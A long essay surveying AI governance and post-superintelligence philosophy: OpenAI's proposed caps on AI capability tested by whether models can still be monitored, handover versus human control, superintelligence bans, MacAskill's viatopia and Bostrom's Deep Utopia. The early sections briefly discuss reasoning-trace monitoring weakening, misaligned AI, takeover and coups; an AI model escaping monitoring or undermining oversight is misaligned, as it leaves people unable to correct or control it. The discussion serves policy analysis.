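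Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want to keep AI from getting so far ahead that this happens. In their OpenAI statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman has warned that one current monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes out, may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

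Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The statement proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Hours earlier, Amodei had called instead for a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei's version seems more likely to hold, at least within one country, because a company that falls behind can leave a voluntary agreement but not a law.

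Mowshowitz doubts that any such arrangement would last. He writes on thezvi that every alternative to handover he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or so unstable that it would collapse. As an example, he discusses a later post by Barak, who would have aligned AI help people monitor other systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

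The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, similarly complained that Wang's post gave "no hint of what alternative he has in mind". This is a little harsh, because Wang separately mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's call for labs to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself. Zuckerberg's proposal is close to the limit Kokotajlo recommended to the Senate.

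Mowshowitz is probably right that people can't stay in control of superintelligence unless somebody restrains competition. But a decision not to build it needs the same restraint, since one country or company could break a ban as easily as a cap. An early ban does have a practical advantage, because a cheater would start further back than under a cap, where developers keep very powerful systems running just below the limit and could pass it quickly. But governments may find a cap easier to accept because they would give up fewer benefits. Overall, the difference between the two options seems smaller than Mowshowitz suggests.

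### What would have to be ready

Supporters of handover would need a way to check an AI's loyalties without relying on the company that made it. They would also need a way to dismiss the AI without its cooperation, which probably means keeping some essential equipment and trained officials outside its control. A government could start by giving AI authority over something minor, under a law that expires after a few years unless the legislature renews it. If voters grew used to letting such laws expire and then renewing them, they would have some evidence that they could still withdraw the AI's authority.

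People who want to keep humans in charge need limits that apply to every developer, and inspectors who can check that developers comply. They also need to know how much control companies have already given to AI. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, has asked for companies to report to the government how much work they have automated. Rival countries might have to agree on a minimum time for humans to make military decisions, because a country that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage.

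Opponents of building superintelligence need a law and a treaty to prevent it. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new Cabinet-level agency, Common Dreams reports. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a worldwide ban because there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling such systems. Successful alignment would greatly weaken this argument, but not Mowshowitz's. A treaty would need inspections of chips and data centres much like those in Plan A, but with no planned end date.

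Whichever side prevails, someone should decide which orders military AI must refuse, and do so before superintelligence arrives, because much simpler systems could help with a coup. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. For an AI soldier, that instruction would be incomplete unless it specified whose oversight counts when a president and a court give opposite orders.

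## MacAskill's viatopia as an aim when the best future is unknown

Whoever governs after superintelligence, people or AI, will need something to aim for. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like. He proposes aiming first for a society that would be good at working that out. He calls this society viatopia, which he explains as "by way of this place".

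The reasoning behind viatopia starts in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays he wrote partly with Moorhouse. He assumes success in a broad sense. Humanity "survives" if it avoids extinction, a takeover by AI with worthless goals, and anything else that would leave the future with almost no value. He leaves open who is in charge afterwards and what they want.

### Survival times value

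MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*

*S* is the chance that humanity survives this century. *F* is how good the future would be on average if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill uses 80 percent for *S* and 10 percent for *F*, which he describes as close to his own views.

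| | *S* | *F* | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Surviving futures get somewhat better | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Every surviving future is the best feasible | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Making survival certain adds 2 points, the same as raising *F* from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. Raising *F* to 100 percent would add 72 points, 36 times as much.

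Only proportional changes matter in a product, and going from 10 to 12.5 is an increase of a quarter, just like going from 80 to 100. An increase of 2.5 points may therefore be harder than it sounds. The table shows how much room there is to improve *F*, but not whether anyone can do it.

The same caution applies to the formula in the first section, *p* × (*G*₁ − *G*₀), where an unprepared success had a value of 0.50. MacAskill would put that value nearer 0.10. If a law on who directs the first superintelligence still added 0.05, it would be worth as much as raising the chance of success by 15 percentage points, instead of three. But if the law added a tenth of the existing value, as it did when it raised 0.50 to 0.55, it would still be worth only three percentage points. A low estimate of *F* strengthens the case for preparing only if the gains from preparing don't shrink with it.

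The model also treats *S* and *F* as unrelated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and an *F* of 1 percent. The averages are the same as before, but 95 percent of preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, where *F* is only 1 percent. On these numbers, from a supplement to *Better Futures*, preventing a catastrophe is worth only about a fifth of what the simple model implies. Anything that makes the world better run would raise both factors, so the choice between them is partly artificial.

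*F* is also an average, so the same value can describe very different prospects. An *F* of 10 percent could mean a reliably mediocre future, or an equal chance of an excellent future and one far worse than extinction. And MacAskill sets aside whether a future must come about fairly to be great.

### Why a pleasant future could fall far short

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they like, and have restored the Earth's environment. They think this future could still miss most of the value within reach, and that its inhabitants might never notice. For example, the inhabitants might own enormous numbers of digital minds whose lives are far worse than they could be. They might also redesign themselves for constant bliss when friendship and understanding are what matter, or keep their friendships and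 pass up the bliss when only pleasure matters. People in the past often failed to see the worst wrongs of their own societies, sometimes even when they were the victims.

A toy model shows how a few mistakes could do so much damage. In it, the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best outcome in 10,000 has a value of about 0.64. The average future is about 5 percent as good as that, and fewer than one in a hundred is even half as good.

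This assumes the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one of them right would probably do better on the others too. If all five always had the same score, the target would be much wider, though still narrow, with the average future reaching 17 percent of the best and 13 percent of futures getting at least halfway.

The other main argument is about size. People could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Many readers will object that one perfect galaxy is almost good enough.

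MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it is hard to turn this intuition into a consistent theory. Suppose good things can add only a limited amount of value, and common-sense utopia reaches more than half that limit. If the theory counts bad things separately and just as heavily, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose half its value because one part in 10²² had gone wrong, since that adds up to a whole star system of misery. If the theory instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, such flaws can matter little. But then adding a single utopian solar system would make a great universe out of one in which happiness and horror exactly cancel out.

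These are real difficulties, but someone can be unsure which theory is right. Suppose a person gives equal weight to three theories, and common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, which has no upper limit. The average is 0.53, more than half the value of the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this way of averaging because it sets the best feasible future at 1 on every theory. Someone who used it and learned that the universe was a billion times larger than expected would have to give the unlimited theory about a billionth of its former weight in every decision. That does seem absurd. But the methods they prefer give the most influence to the most demanding theory, and they admit that such comparisons are "very thorny". MacAskill's estimate of *F* depends heavily on how one compares the theories.

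### Hitting the target anyway

Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for those few. People might similarly reach a near-best future by aiming for it. MacAskill once put *F* below 1 percent, but arguments like this persuaded him to raise it to between 5 and 10 percent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will come to agree about what is good, even though they already agree on a great deal and superintelligent advisers could correct their factual errors and bad reasoning. Most present agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Once everybody has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement will want very different things, and the futures they want may differ more as they become able to pursue those aims further.

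Moral philosophy doesn't offer much reassurance either. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't care to act on them. If there are none, it's unclear why everyone's reflections should lead to the same conclusions. Some commentators replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want, so exact agreement would matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this confidence to a six-year-old's certainty of staying best friends with a classmate forever, because reflection might enormously change both the commentators and the other people.

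They find trade more promising. If most people want common-sense utopia and a small group wants as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take everything else. Both would get nearly all they hoped for. But trade helps little when two groups each want every galaxy for a different purpose. It also fails if nobody with anything to trade holds the correct moral view, which becomes more likely if a few people hold all the power.

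Threats could also undo the gains. One group might threaten to create something another group abhors unless the other group meets its demands. If people used 1 percent of all resources to carry out such threats, and bad things mattered 100 times as much as good ones, the total value would be 0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe.

### A definition with room for a coin toss

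In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the word means a society that is still a stage on the way but is already "on track" for a future close to the best one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. In the notes to the version in Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50 percent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile, so only one in 10,000 of the ways things could go from here would be better. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome means the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks that no future founded on a coup can be great may rate such a future lower.

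This definition allows more risk than "on track" suggests. A society with a 50 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 50 percent chance of extinction would qualify, but one certain to reach 49 percent of the best feasible future's value would not. If the chance of survival stayed at 80 percent, *F* would have to be 62.5 percent to meet the definition, more than six times MacAskill's estimate for today's world.

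For moral views on which value can't be measured in numbers, MacAskill offers an alternative test, which a society passes if it is very likely to reach a near-best outcome and very unlikely to reach an astronomically bad one. The coin-toss society would fail this test. The test seems closer to what most people would want from a safe stopping place.

### Other ways to aim

A utopian picks an ideal society and tries to build it. MacAskill thinks this approach has a terrible record, because the ideal societies philosophers have described since Plato now look quite dystopian. He expects any utopia people design today to look just as bad to their descendants.

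The opposite approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. Its great advantage is that people can see whether each fix works. MacAskill objects that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that piecemeal reformers have no way to choose between them. For example, they would have no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions. Viatopia gives a clearer answer, but only by putting the long-term future ahead of patients who would die in the meantime.

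MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the period must be long, because superintelligence might do the thinking quickly. Viatopia also doesn't require a final agreement, provided people who still disagree can trade.

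Robert Nozick's framework for utopias is another candidate. Different communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on the others. It works best for people who are able to leave. A digital mind that its owner can copy, edit or switch off would gain little from the right to leave.

Eric Drexler, who writes about future technology, proposes "Paretopia", which relies on abundance. If cooperation makes everyone vastly richer, most people should care much more about securing that cooperation than about getting a bigger share. The argument works better for people who want a comfortable life than for people who want every galaxy.

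### Goods for any purpose

The political philosopher John Rawls described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests there are similar goods for whole societies. The table shows each item on his provisional list alongside views whose holders might reject it.

| Good | Who might not want it |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | The post-growth school, if abundance requires ever more energy and materials |
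| Scientific knowledge and technology | Religious conservatives who think technology destroys virtuous ways of life |
| Coordination to avoid war and similar contests | Revolutionaries who expect coordination to protect an unjust order |
| Gains from trade | People who think some things should never be for sale |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | People so worried about future suffering that they would prefer no future at all |

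Most of these objections are to particular uses of a good on the list, so the list is fairly neutral in practice. For example, a religious community can use coordination and wealth to protect its way of life. The last objection is more fundamental, but few people hold it.

MacAskill also lists conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. It should make decisions in ways that help people realise what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. These conditions are much less neutral, since someone who believes God has already revealed the truth has little reason to encourage doubt about it.

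A believer might still accept them as a compromise. Without them, whoever happened to hold power would shape the future according to their own view, and most views would lose out. This argument works only before people know who will win, like the argument for signing the Windfall Clause early.

### What MacAskill has added since

In *Viatopia*, MacAskill promised later essays on what such a society would look like in practice. Forethought's list of his work, *William MacAskill*, runs to April 2026 and includes no other title with the word "viatopia", but several of the essays deal with parts of the problem. He also discussed it with Robert Wiblin in February 2026. A summary of the interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, lists the main questions as how widely to spread power, whether humans, AI systems or future generations should hold it, and when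 and how to make the major decisions.

MacAskill wants power spread widely. Some people who worry about extinction would prefer a single strong authority to get humanity through the dangerous period. He replies that any one ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and would have no equals to argue with. People who have won absolute power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, have also tended to be morally worse than most people.

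Forethought has designed an international project to build superintelligence, led mainly by democracies. Critics called it a perfect setting for a power grab. MacAskill admitted to Wiblin that there is a "huge tension" here, but he thinks a project run by the United States alone would be worse. If each of five democracies had an independent one-in-five chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be about 1 in 3,000. The chance that at least one did would be 67 percent, so the other members would need real power to block any that did. MacAskill hopes writing the AI's rules together would help, because every member would want the AI to refuse to assist a coup in any of the others.

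He also discussed Tom Davidson's idea of "moral public goods", things that many people care about a little but not enough to pay for alone. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on ending poverty at one cent. None of them would give a dollar alone. But if they all sign a binding agreement to give a dollar each, a million dollars goes to the poor, which each person values at $10,000, far more than the dollar they gave. Superintelligence might make such agreements easy to negotiate and enforce. This makes trade look more promising, since people who are only weakly altruistic could still fund a lot of good.

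MacAskill's view of the best future has kept changing too. *Better Futures* reasons that if value grows in proportion to resources, the ideal is to repeat the single best use of them everywhere. He has since developed the "saturation view", on which copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, so the best future contains many different kinds. A society that had committed itself to the first ideal in 2025 would have had reason to regret it within a year.

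### No one knows how to do it

MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his approach. In the supplement, he and Trammell guess that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times larger than the problem of survival. They also guess that it is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, which roughly cancel out. Multiplying these guesses would put work on better futures about 100 times ahead of work on survival. They conclude only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", so they presumably don't put much trust in the multiplication.

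They point out that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to do it, until research and new organisations changed this. They recommend starting with small versions of the large questions, such as who owns what a company mines from an asteroid. But AI safety took many years to become a field, and the supplement says that this kind of work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. If Kokotajlo's forecast for automated AI research is about right, it makes more sense to help existing institutions avoid irreversible decisions than to found a new discipline.

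### Who is "we"?

A reader of *Viatopia* objected that it relies too heavily on "we". The reader argued that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go and the rest can't agree on anything important, so hoping for consensus is itself utopian. MacAskill's own doubts about moral agreement support the point about disagreement. Viatopia might survive the objection because it requires agreement only on how to decide, which may be easier to reach. But people would still have to agree on who gets a say, including whether AI systems do.

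*Viatopia and Buy-In* is more hopeful. It argues that most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have met their main needs and wishes, so abundance could satisfy them while deeper reflection continues. This would reduce opposition but wouldn't create much support. People who are happy with common-sense utopia have little reason to ask whether something is missing, and if nobody asks, society could stay there permanently.

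### Open for whom?

Keeping options open requires someone with the power to stop others from closing them. For example, a hundred-year ban on settling other stars would require a government able to stop every launch. The ban would also satisfy neither the people who want to leave now nor those who think the stars should stay untouched forever.

Viatopia would lock something in, because its procedures have to be hard to overturn. MacAskill compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment. But the delegates also barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment that would have lifted this restriction sooner. The process stayed open to those who had a say in it, at the expense of enslaved people, who had none. Digital minds could easily be left without a say in viatopia's procedures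 and be harmed in the same way.

One reader suggested that society should never settle on a final answer. MacAskill's definition allows this, since an outcome is a whole history, and a history of endless revision could be among the best. But even that society would have to make some irreversible choices, such as which resources to use up.

A more practical measure is to give new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. *Better Futures* reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill concedes that each renewal could set off an expensive struggle for influence.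 If a law came up for renewal after superintelligence arrived, whoever had gained the most power by then could rewrite it. Its drafters would therefore need to decide in advance who can vote on the renewal.

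## Bostrom's Deep Utopia and life when human work is no longer needed

MacAskill would rather not describe the best future, because he expects any description written today to be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also gives few details, but he asks what people would do there all day. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was about what happens if AI development goes wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that it goes about as well as possible and argues that people would then face the new problem of what to live for.

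### Why he assumes so much

In the book, people build superintelligence safely and govern it well, so nobody stages a coup or keeps all the income. They also reach technological maturity, with nearly all the capabilities that physics allows, including the ability to rebuild their own bodies and brains. Human effort is then no longer needed for any practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental".

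Bostrom doesn't suggest that utopia is close. "We appear in no imminent danger of running out of woe", he writes, in a line that Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia* quotes. He assumes such an extreme future to isolate one question. Physicists use particle accelerators to create extreme conditions that reveal what matter consists of, and Bostrom hopes that imagining an extreme future will similarly reveal what human values consist of.

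The method makes sense because people usually do things for several reasons at once. Someone who runs every morning may do it for her health, for the company, because she enjoys it and because she would feel guilty if she stopped. She probably can't tell which of these reasons would be enough alone. Removing the practical reasons shows which others remain. If Bostrom had kept even one serious problem, such as an incurable disease, readers could have answered that people would find purpose in curing it.

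Bostrom's other, more practical reason is that civilisation seems to be approaching a point at which it must choose what kind of future it wants. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton thinks both reasons are excellent, but he complains in his review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), that Bostrom gives them in the opening pages and never returns to them.

### Losing a job and losing a reason to run

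Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of any practical need for effort "deep redundancy". In one of his examples, people who no longer need jobs still have to exercise to stay fit, but under deep redundancy a drug could give them the same physical benefits.

Suppose the woman who runs every morning is a personal trainer. When AI coaches become better and cheaper than she is, she loses her clients. A public dividend might replace her income, but not the respect and routine that came with the job. She still has a good reason to run, because she will become unfit if she stops. Then somebody invents tiny machines that condition her body while she sleeps. Running now brings her no physical benefit that the machines couldn't provide. If she also ran to clear her head, a safe drug could do that too.

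Bostrom recommends a "leisure culture" for shallow redundancy. Schools and customs would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games, food and conversation, and to develop their characters through them. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points to groups who already live somewhat like this, including aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and the retired. These examples are encouraging, but they are an imperfect test of a leisure culture because aristocrats enjoyed a status that depended on other people not having it, monks chose their life, and most retired people can look back on decades of being useful.

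Deep redundancy includes activities that people seldom think of as work. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes how, in Bostrom's account, shopping, exercise, learning and parenting each lose their point once people can have the result without the effort.

People would still have to learn things for themselves after most other work was no longer needed. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains what loading a skill directly into someone's brain would require. A machine would have to read the connections between the brain's cells, perhaps trillions of them, and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate which ones to change without damaging other memories or the person's character, and physically change them. Bostrom thinks this needs a mature superintelligence, so until one exists, people will still have to read a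 book to understand it.

Parenting is the most uncomfortable example. The Independent quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a perfect AI substitute for a parent, so that "DIY parenting" would slightly harm the child. A father who insisted on putting his daughter to bed himself would then be placing his own enjoyment ahead of her interests.

### Five answers

Bostrom gives five answers, which he calls rings of defence. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten presents the book's answers as a series for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

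The least demanding answer is pleasure. At technological maturity people could adjust their brains to feel wonderful all the time, and Bostrom asks readers not to reject this just because the nearest things available today, such as drugs, are so shabby. His earlier *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) tries to convey this feeling. Its narrator is one of the reader's possible future selves, who has a secure life, a much larger mind and far greater well-being. The narrator asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, then says it is no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun", written in yellow ink, is to the sun.

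The runner could therefore have her runner's high in bed. She could also have the sense of profound meaning that some people report after mystical visions, so she would never have to feel that her life is empty. The remaining worry is that she would be mistaken, because she would feel triumphant without having done anything.

Rich experience gives her something worth feeling good about. She could walk through the woods at dawn with a far keener eye than any painter's, or read great novels with the judgement of a great critic. Bostrom isn't sure whether somebody who lived for a billion years would run out of art or of profound truths. But he points out that some pleasures don't wear out. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. (That is a little over two cups a day from birth.)

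A life of appreciating things could still seem too passive. Bostrom's third answer is activity that people do for its own sake. For example, someone might run because it is a good way to spend a morning. Her running would still have a point if machines kept her fit, because she doesn't run for fitness.

The runner may also want something to aim at. Bostrom's fourth answer is artificial purpose, and his example is climbing Everest. A utopian could ask to appear on the summit, but people can already hire helicopters, and climbers don't count that as climbing. The runner could likewise decide to finish a marathon on her own legs.

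People can drop a purpose they set for themselves whenever they are tired, but others can give them one that is harder to drop. Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, which gives the second a real reason to climb. The first person also benefits, by doing the second a favour. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests the World Cup as a more natural case, since millions of fans truly care who wins.

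Such purposes depend on human attention, one of the few things Russell expects to stay scarce. If everyone has one project and follows 20 other people's, the average project has 20 followers, however rich the world is. A few stars with a billion fans each would leave fewer followers for everyone else. Friends who follow one another's projects could probably give more people a purpose than any championship could.

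Bostrom's last answer is ties to culture and tradition. The Independent gives handmade gifts as an example. A robot might knit a better scarf than a grandfather could, but it wouldn't be a scarf he had made. A robot also can't fast on someone's behalf or keep the promise that someone made to a dying friend. Bostrom told Bi that if a robot replaced a parent so well that nobody noticed, the child would still have lost something, at least in the view of anyone who cares about truth in relationships. This partly answers his own example of the perfect AI parent, since the father may be worse at bedtime than the machine, but only he has a relationship with his daughter to continue.

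### Which reasons survive

In nearly all the surviving purposes, the goal itself includes who does the thing or how they do it. A machine can make a runner fit, but she can only achieve the goal of running a marathon unaided by running it herself.

| Reason to run | If nobody needs a job | If nobody needs to make an effort |
|---|---|---|
| To earn money as a trainer | Gone | Gone |
| To stay fit | Survives | Gone |
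| To raise money for a cure | Survives while the disease does | Gone |
| For the pleasure | Survives | The pleasure survives but no longer requires running |
| To see the woods at dawn | Survives | Survives, though she could walk or be carried |
| For the sake of running | Survives | Survives |
| To win a race | Survives | Survives if the runners keep to rules about bodies and equipment |
| To keep a promise, or honour somebody who loved running | Survives | Survives |

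Some paid work survives for the same reason. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians, because people may insist on a human in these jobs even if a machine could do all the same work.

The loss in the third row is probably the most painful. Many people want to be needed, and in deep utopia nobody is needed in the way that a doctor is needed today. Alexander replies that most people aren't transforming society now and get by perfectly well. But ordinary people have more to lose than his reply suggests, because others still depend on them, as forty passengers do on a bus driver who would leave them stranded if she stayed at home.

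Bostrom gave another reply in an interview with Clearer Thinking. He thinks there are "quiet" values that people hardly notice while they have urgent problems, but that might guide their lives once those problems are gone. Honouring the dead may be one of them. This would give people in utopia something to do, but it doesn't follow that the quiet values would matter more than they do now. Suppose visiting a grandmother's grave has an importance of 1 and feeding one's children has an importance of 100. If people no longer need to feed their children, the visit moves to the top of the list, but its importance is still 1.

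### Does a meaningful life have to change anything?

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this test, because AI would produce whatever was valuable with or without people's help. He then asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around them. Utopia would offer more chances to do that than the present world.

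Bostrom develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a life can be meaningful without producing anything good. Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals, so someone who already agrees with Metz has little reason to adopt it.

Bostrom also argues that lives in utopia could be so rich in other ways that they would be worth having even with less meaning. This may be right, but as Hammerton points out, the argument needs an account of how much pleasure or beauty makes up for a given loss of meaning. Bostrom separates the ingredients of a good life but doesn't weigh them against each other.

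### If people could predict every race

Alexander doubts that even sport and religion would survive. Weightlifting results depend on biology and training. If scientists understood both completely, a computer could predict exactly how much each lifter would lift in two years. Lifters would then compete only on how faithfully they followed the programme, and somebody would lose the gold medal because they missed a session for their mother's funeral. If athletes had artificial bodies, the owner of the best body would win, and it would be hard to define an unfair advantage.

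The prediction would spoil the contest more than it would spoil the lifting itself. A runner who knows she will finish in four hours and six minutes still has to run the race. Athletes could also agree not to consult the computer. Agreeing on what counts as a fair body is harder, and they would need inspectors to enforce the rule. But people seem to stay interested in contests that machines would win. The Economist reports that computers can easily beat people at e-sports, yet forecasters expect the industry's revenue to grow by 20 percent a year, to nearly $11 billion by 2032.

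Alexander imagines people becoming clever enough to find out which religion is true, if any, and worship then perhaps feeling like filling in a tax return. This is less convincing, since plenty of believers already feel certain and don't seem to find worship emptier. Finding out that no religion was true would do more damage, though people could still honour their ancestors.

Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where people suspend utopia. Someone who fell into a crevasse while climbing Everest in such a zone could really die. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber changes their mind while lying there, and whether the law should allow zones with no way to call for help. People would have to settle such questions through politics, which Alexander thinks could itself be a source of meaning, one that Bostrom barely discusses.

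### Complaints about the book

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) argues that Bostrom relies too much on social sources of purpose, reflects the values of rich Western academics, and neglects traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. If a Buddhist monk is right that craving a purpose contributes to unhappiness, deep redundancy is more an opportunity than a problem, and people who want to prepare for it should learn to want less.

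Others wanted a clearer answer. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a complaint that the book builds to its main question and then abruptly runs out of time on page 427. The book consists of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, interrupted by students. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, this format lets the real Bostrom keep some distance from his ideas and attack them from several sides. It also lets him avoid saying which of them he believes.

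Alexander's main complaint is that none of the book's several short stories takes place in utopia. He isn't sure he could write such a story himself and make the characters' lives look happy and meaningful from outside. The *Letter* comes closest, but its narrator mostly insists that human words can't express what life there is like, and offers "no blueprint". This is an honest position if minds in utopia are as different from ours as Bostrom supposes, but it means readers have to take the narrator's word that life there is good.

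### Piper and Hanania on an uninviting abundance

In late 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper published "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" in The Argument, an online magazine. The title refers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. Piper supposes instead that AI goes well and makes the world enormously rich. She writes that futurists promise a hundredfold or thousandfold rise in GDP, yet there is "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She thinks that if AI becomes as powerful as researchers expect, people should be able to build "a world that we are actively eager to live in".

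Richard Hanania, a political commentator, quotes this passage in *Humans Were Never in Control* (2026) and says the essay annoyed him. He subtitled his answer of 21 November "Stop demanding the impossible".

He has a point if Piper is asking somebody to guarantee everyone a life they look forward to, because no society has ever done that. But people can improve a society that nobody controls. No one designed the industrial city, yet campaigners and legislators added sewers and parks and shortened the working week. Piper seems to be asking for that kind of improvement. She grants that AI brings the wealth and asks people to aim for more than wealth.

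Piper's complaint also applies much earlier than Bostrom's. An economy could grow a hundredfold long before anyone can edit a brain, so most people in her world would be facing shallow redundancy. Bostrom's answer to that is a leisure culture, but this is rather general, and somebody would have to build it. More goods alone might not help for long, since few people with full refrigerators wake up feeling that they live in paradise. The Independent notes that a medieval peasant would think these people had already reached the land of an old dream, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese.

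In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, a more hopeful essay from October, Chapman (2026) argues that people who can't imagine a good future are less likely to get one. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster.) Chapman accepts that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, but he thinks people can imagine what they themselves would do, because if they survive and remain human, they won't be very different. Bostrom doesn't assume that people will remain human in this sense, since in his utopia they can redesign what they enjoy and want. Chapman's approach therefore suits the early years after success much better than technological maturity.

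### What could not wait

Most of the questions in *Deep Utopia* can wait. Deep redundancy requires technologies that a superintelligence would have to invent, and by then people could ask it for help with these questions. Bostrom also told Bi that since his late teens he has thought philosophy has a deadline, after which AI or enhanced humans will do it better. He therefore prefers questions whose answers matter now to those that can wait a few hundred years, and the question of what makes life meaningful at technological maturity seems to be in the second group.

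Shallow redundancy is more urgent. In Plan A, most Americans live without paid work by the time a child who starts school at five in 2026 is 15 or 16. If anything like that is plausible, schools are already teaching people who may never need a job, and changing a curriculum or training teachers takes years. Teaching children to play an instrument, run a club or argue well would do no harm even if jobs survive.

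Permanent changes to human desires also need rules in advance. The *Letter* warns that every emotion has a function, and its narrator advises people to "go easy on your paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well. If Amodei's timetable for better mood and focus is about right, simpler versions of the technology may arrive long before people have that wisdom. Someone who removes their own capacity for boredom may no longer want it back, even if they would have objected to that beforehand. Regulators could require such treatments to be reversible at first, and be especially strict about giving them to children.

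People could also use up some sources of purpose by accident. Bostrom suggests that ignorance might become scarce, and that people with very long lives might save a few mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. Nobody should delay a cure for this reason. The case for waiting is stronger for a puzzle with no practical use, but even after it is solved, a person who wants to work on it can avoid reading the answer. They can no longer be the first to solve it, though, and people who had hoped to prove the Riemann hypothesis lost that chance in November.

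Traditions are harder to restore. If a village choir breaks up because its members prefer to spend their evenings with AI companions, a superintelligence could later teach their grandchildren every song, but it couldn't undo the break in the choir's history. Alexander gives the example of a grandmother who wants her descendants to remember her, a purpose that survives almost anything. Her family can carry out her wish in any future, as long as someone asks her what she wants while she is alive.

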